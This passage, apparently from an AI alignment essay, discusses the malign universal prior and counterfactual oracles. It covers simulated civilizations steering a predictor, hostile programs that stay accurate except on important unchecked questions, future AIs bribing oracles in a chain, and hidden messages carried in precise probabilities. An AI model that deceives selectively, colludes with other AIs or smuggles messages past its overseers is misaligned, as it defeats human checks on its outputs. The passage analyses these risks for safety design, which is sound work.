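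Their answer is to start with the average but let good arguments override it, such as the argument that a particular atmosphere is closest to the one people are used to. They don't give the same preference to whatever would happen by default, because an adversary may have arranged the default. They call this their current best guess and say that making it precise involves many complications. The approach also relies on predictions of futures that never happen, so it fits most naturally with the views that already use imagined worlds or predictors.

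### Predictions that carry someone else's message

Replacing a real trial with a prediction prevents interference with the fish from affecting the answer, but something inside the predictor might try to influence those who read its predictions. This worry is clearest for an idealized predictor based on the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This predictor considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In a simple form, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

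Some short programs would simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, shows that a short program can produce complicated behavior. Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that many such universes would contain beings with preferences, and that these beings would try to influence the predictor and succeed. They would have an incentive to change their simulation's output because that would change our predictions, and so our actions.

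In *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano tells this as a story about a civilization that discovers that its physics is a very simple program and suspects that it exists inside somebody's universal prior. It devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to influencing that person. After a billion billion years of study, it writes the data it wants us to see in several places at once, such as the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, but it never finds out whether this worked.

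Suppose such a program is seven bits shorter than the best honest account of the fish. Its weight is then 2^7, or 128, times as large. If the honest program gives a positive feeding trial a 10% chance and the hostile one gives it 100%, the combined forecast is

(128 × 1 + 1 × 0.1) / 129 = 99.3%.

A single negative result from a real trial would eliminate the hostile program, because the program had predicted that such a result was impossible. It would therefore do best to predict accurately almost everywhere and give a wrong prediction only on an important question that people were unlikely to check. This is another reason to check the important requests more often.

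A critic replied to Christiano that the civilization can't know which part of its universe the program outputs. If the program has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, there are 3^80 combinations, and the inhabitants observe nothing that would let them identify the correct one. Even very intelligent inhabitants could only guess, and the critic doubted that sensible beings would act on such a guess. Christiano answered that they could ignore the rules they couldn't influence and aim at many of the others at once. He also thought a rule that happened to read one particular camera on Earth would be less likely than one they could control. Both arguments depend on how common different output rules are, which nobody can measure.

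*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more basic objection. No computer program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so, strictly speaking, beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. Real predictors don't use it exactly either, and it is unclear how much of the malign prior argument applies to a neural network trained on fish studies. The argument is a more direct concern for designs that weigh hypotheses by simplicity, as QACI does. QACI also favors rules that run quickly, which should help, since simulating a civilization for billions of years takes many steps.

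Counterfactual oracles have a related problem. Erasure removes an oracle's incentive to influence its readers, but the oracle still gets a reward if its answer is erased, and a later AI might control that reward. Suppose the oracle predicts something two days ahead, and a hostile AI would take over the world tomorrow. That AI could promise the oracle a perfect score for an answer that, if people read it, would lead them to release a hostile AI sooner. An oracle that answered a day earlier could then receive the same offer from this earlier AI, and so on back in time.

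Such a chain requires the hostile AI to keep a promise for the benefit of a world it can't affect, and it might not. It also requires oracles whose predictions overlap in time. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist, so people can't rely on having only one. People have suggested limiting predictions to a few minutes ahead, or agreeing on a date that no prediction may cross. A three-month fish trial is too long for the first limit. If the nodes requested one such trial a day, about 90 predictions would overlap at any time.

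Limiting what a prediction can contain is more practical. A probability with 15 decimal places could carry about 50 bits, enough for a short hidden message. If the predictor has to round to the nearest 10%, it has only 11 possible answers, or about 3.5 bits. Rounding 86% to 90% loses very little accuracy, and it limits how much an attacker can achieve. If a random choice among the 11 answers would lead HCH to a harmful conclusion one time in a million, an attacker who picks the worst answer can raise this to at most 11 in a million. But 20 such answers allow more than 10^20 combinations, so the limit offers little protection if HCH reads many predictions together.

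Short answers also leave out information that HCH may need. If the laboratory can report only "sooner" or "no sooner", HCH will never learn that the fish swam in circles. Limiting the length of answers doesn't protect against false ones either. If the ban depends on whether the treated fish feed sooner, an attacker can decide the verdict by controlling that single bit.
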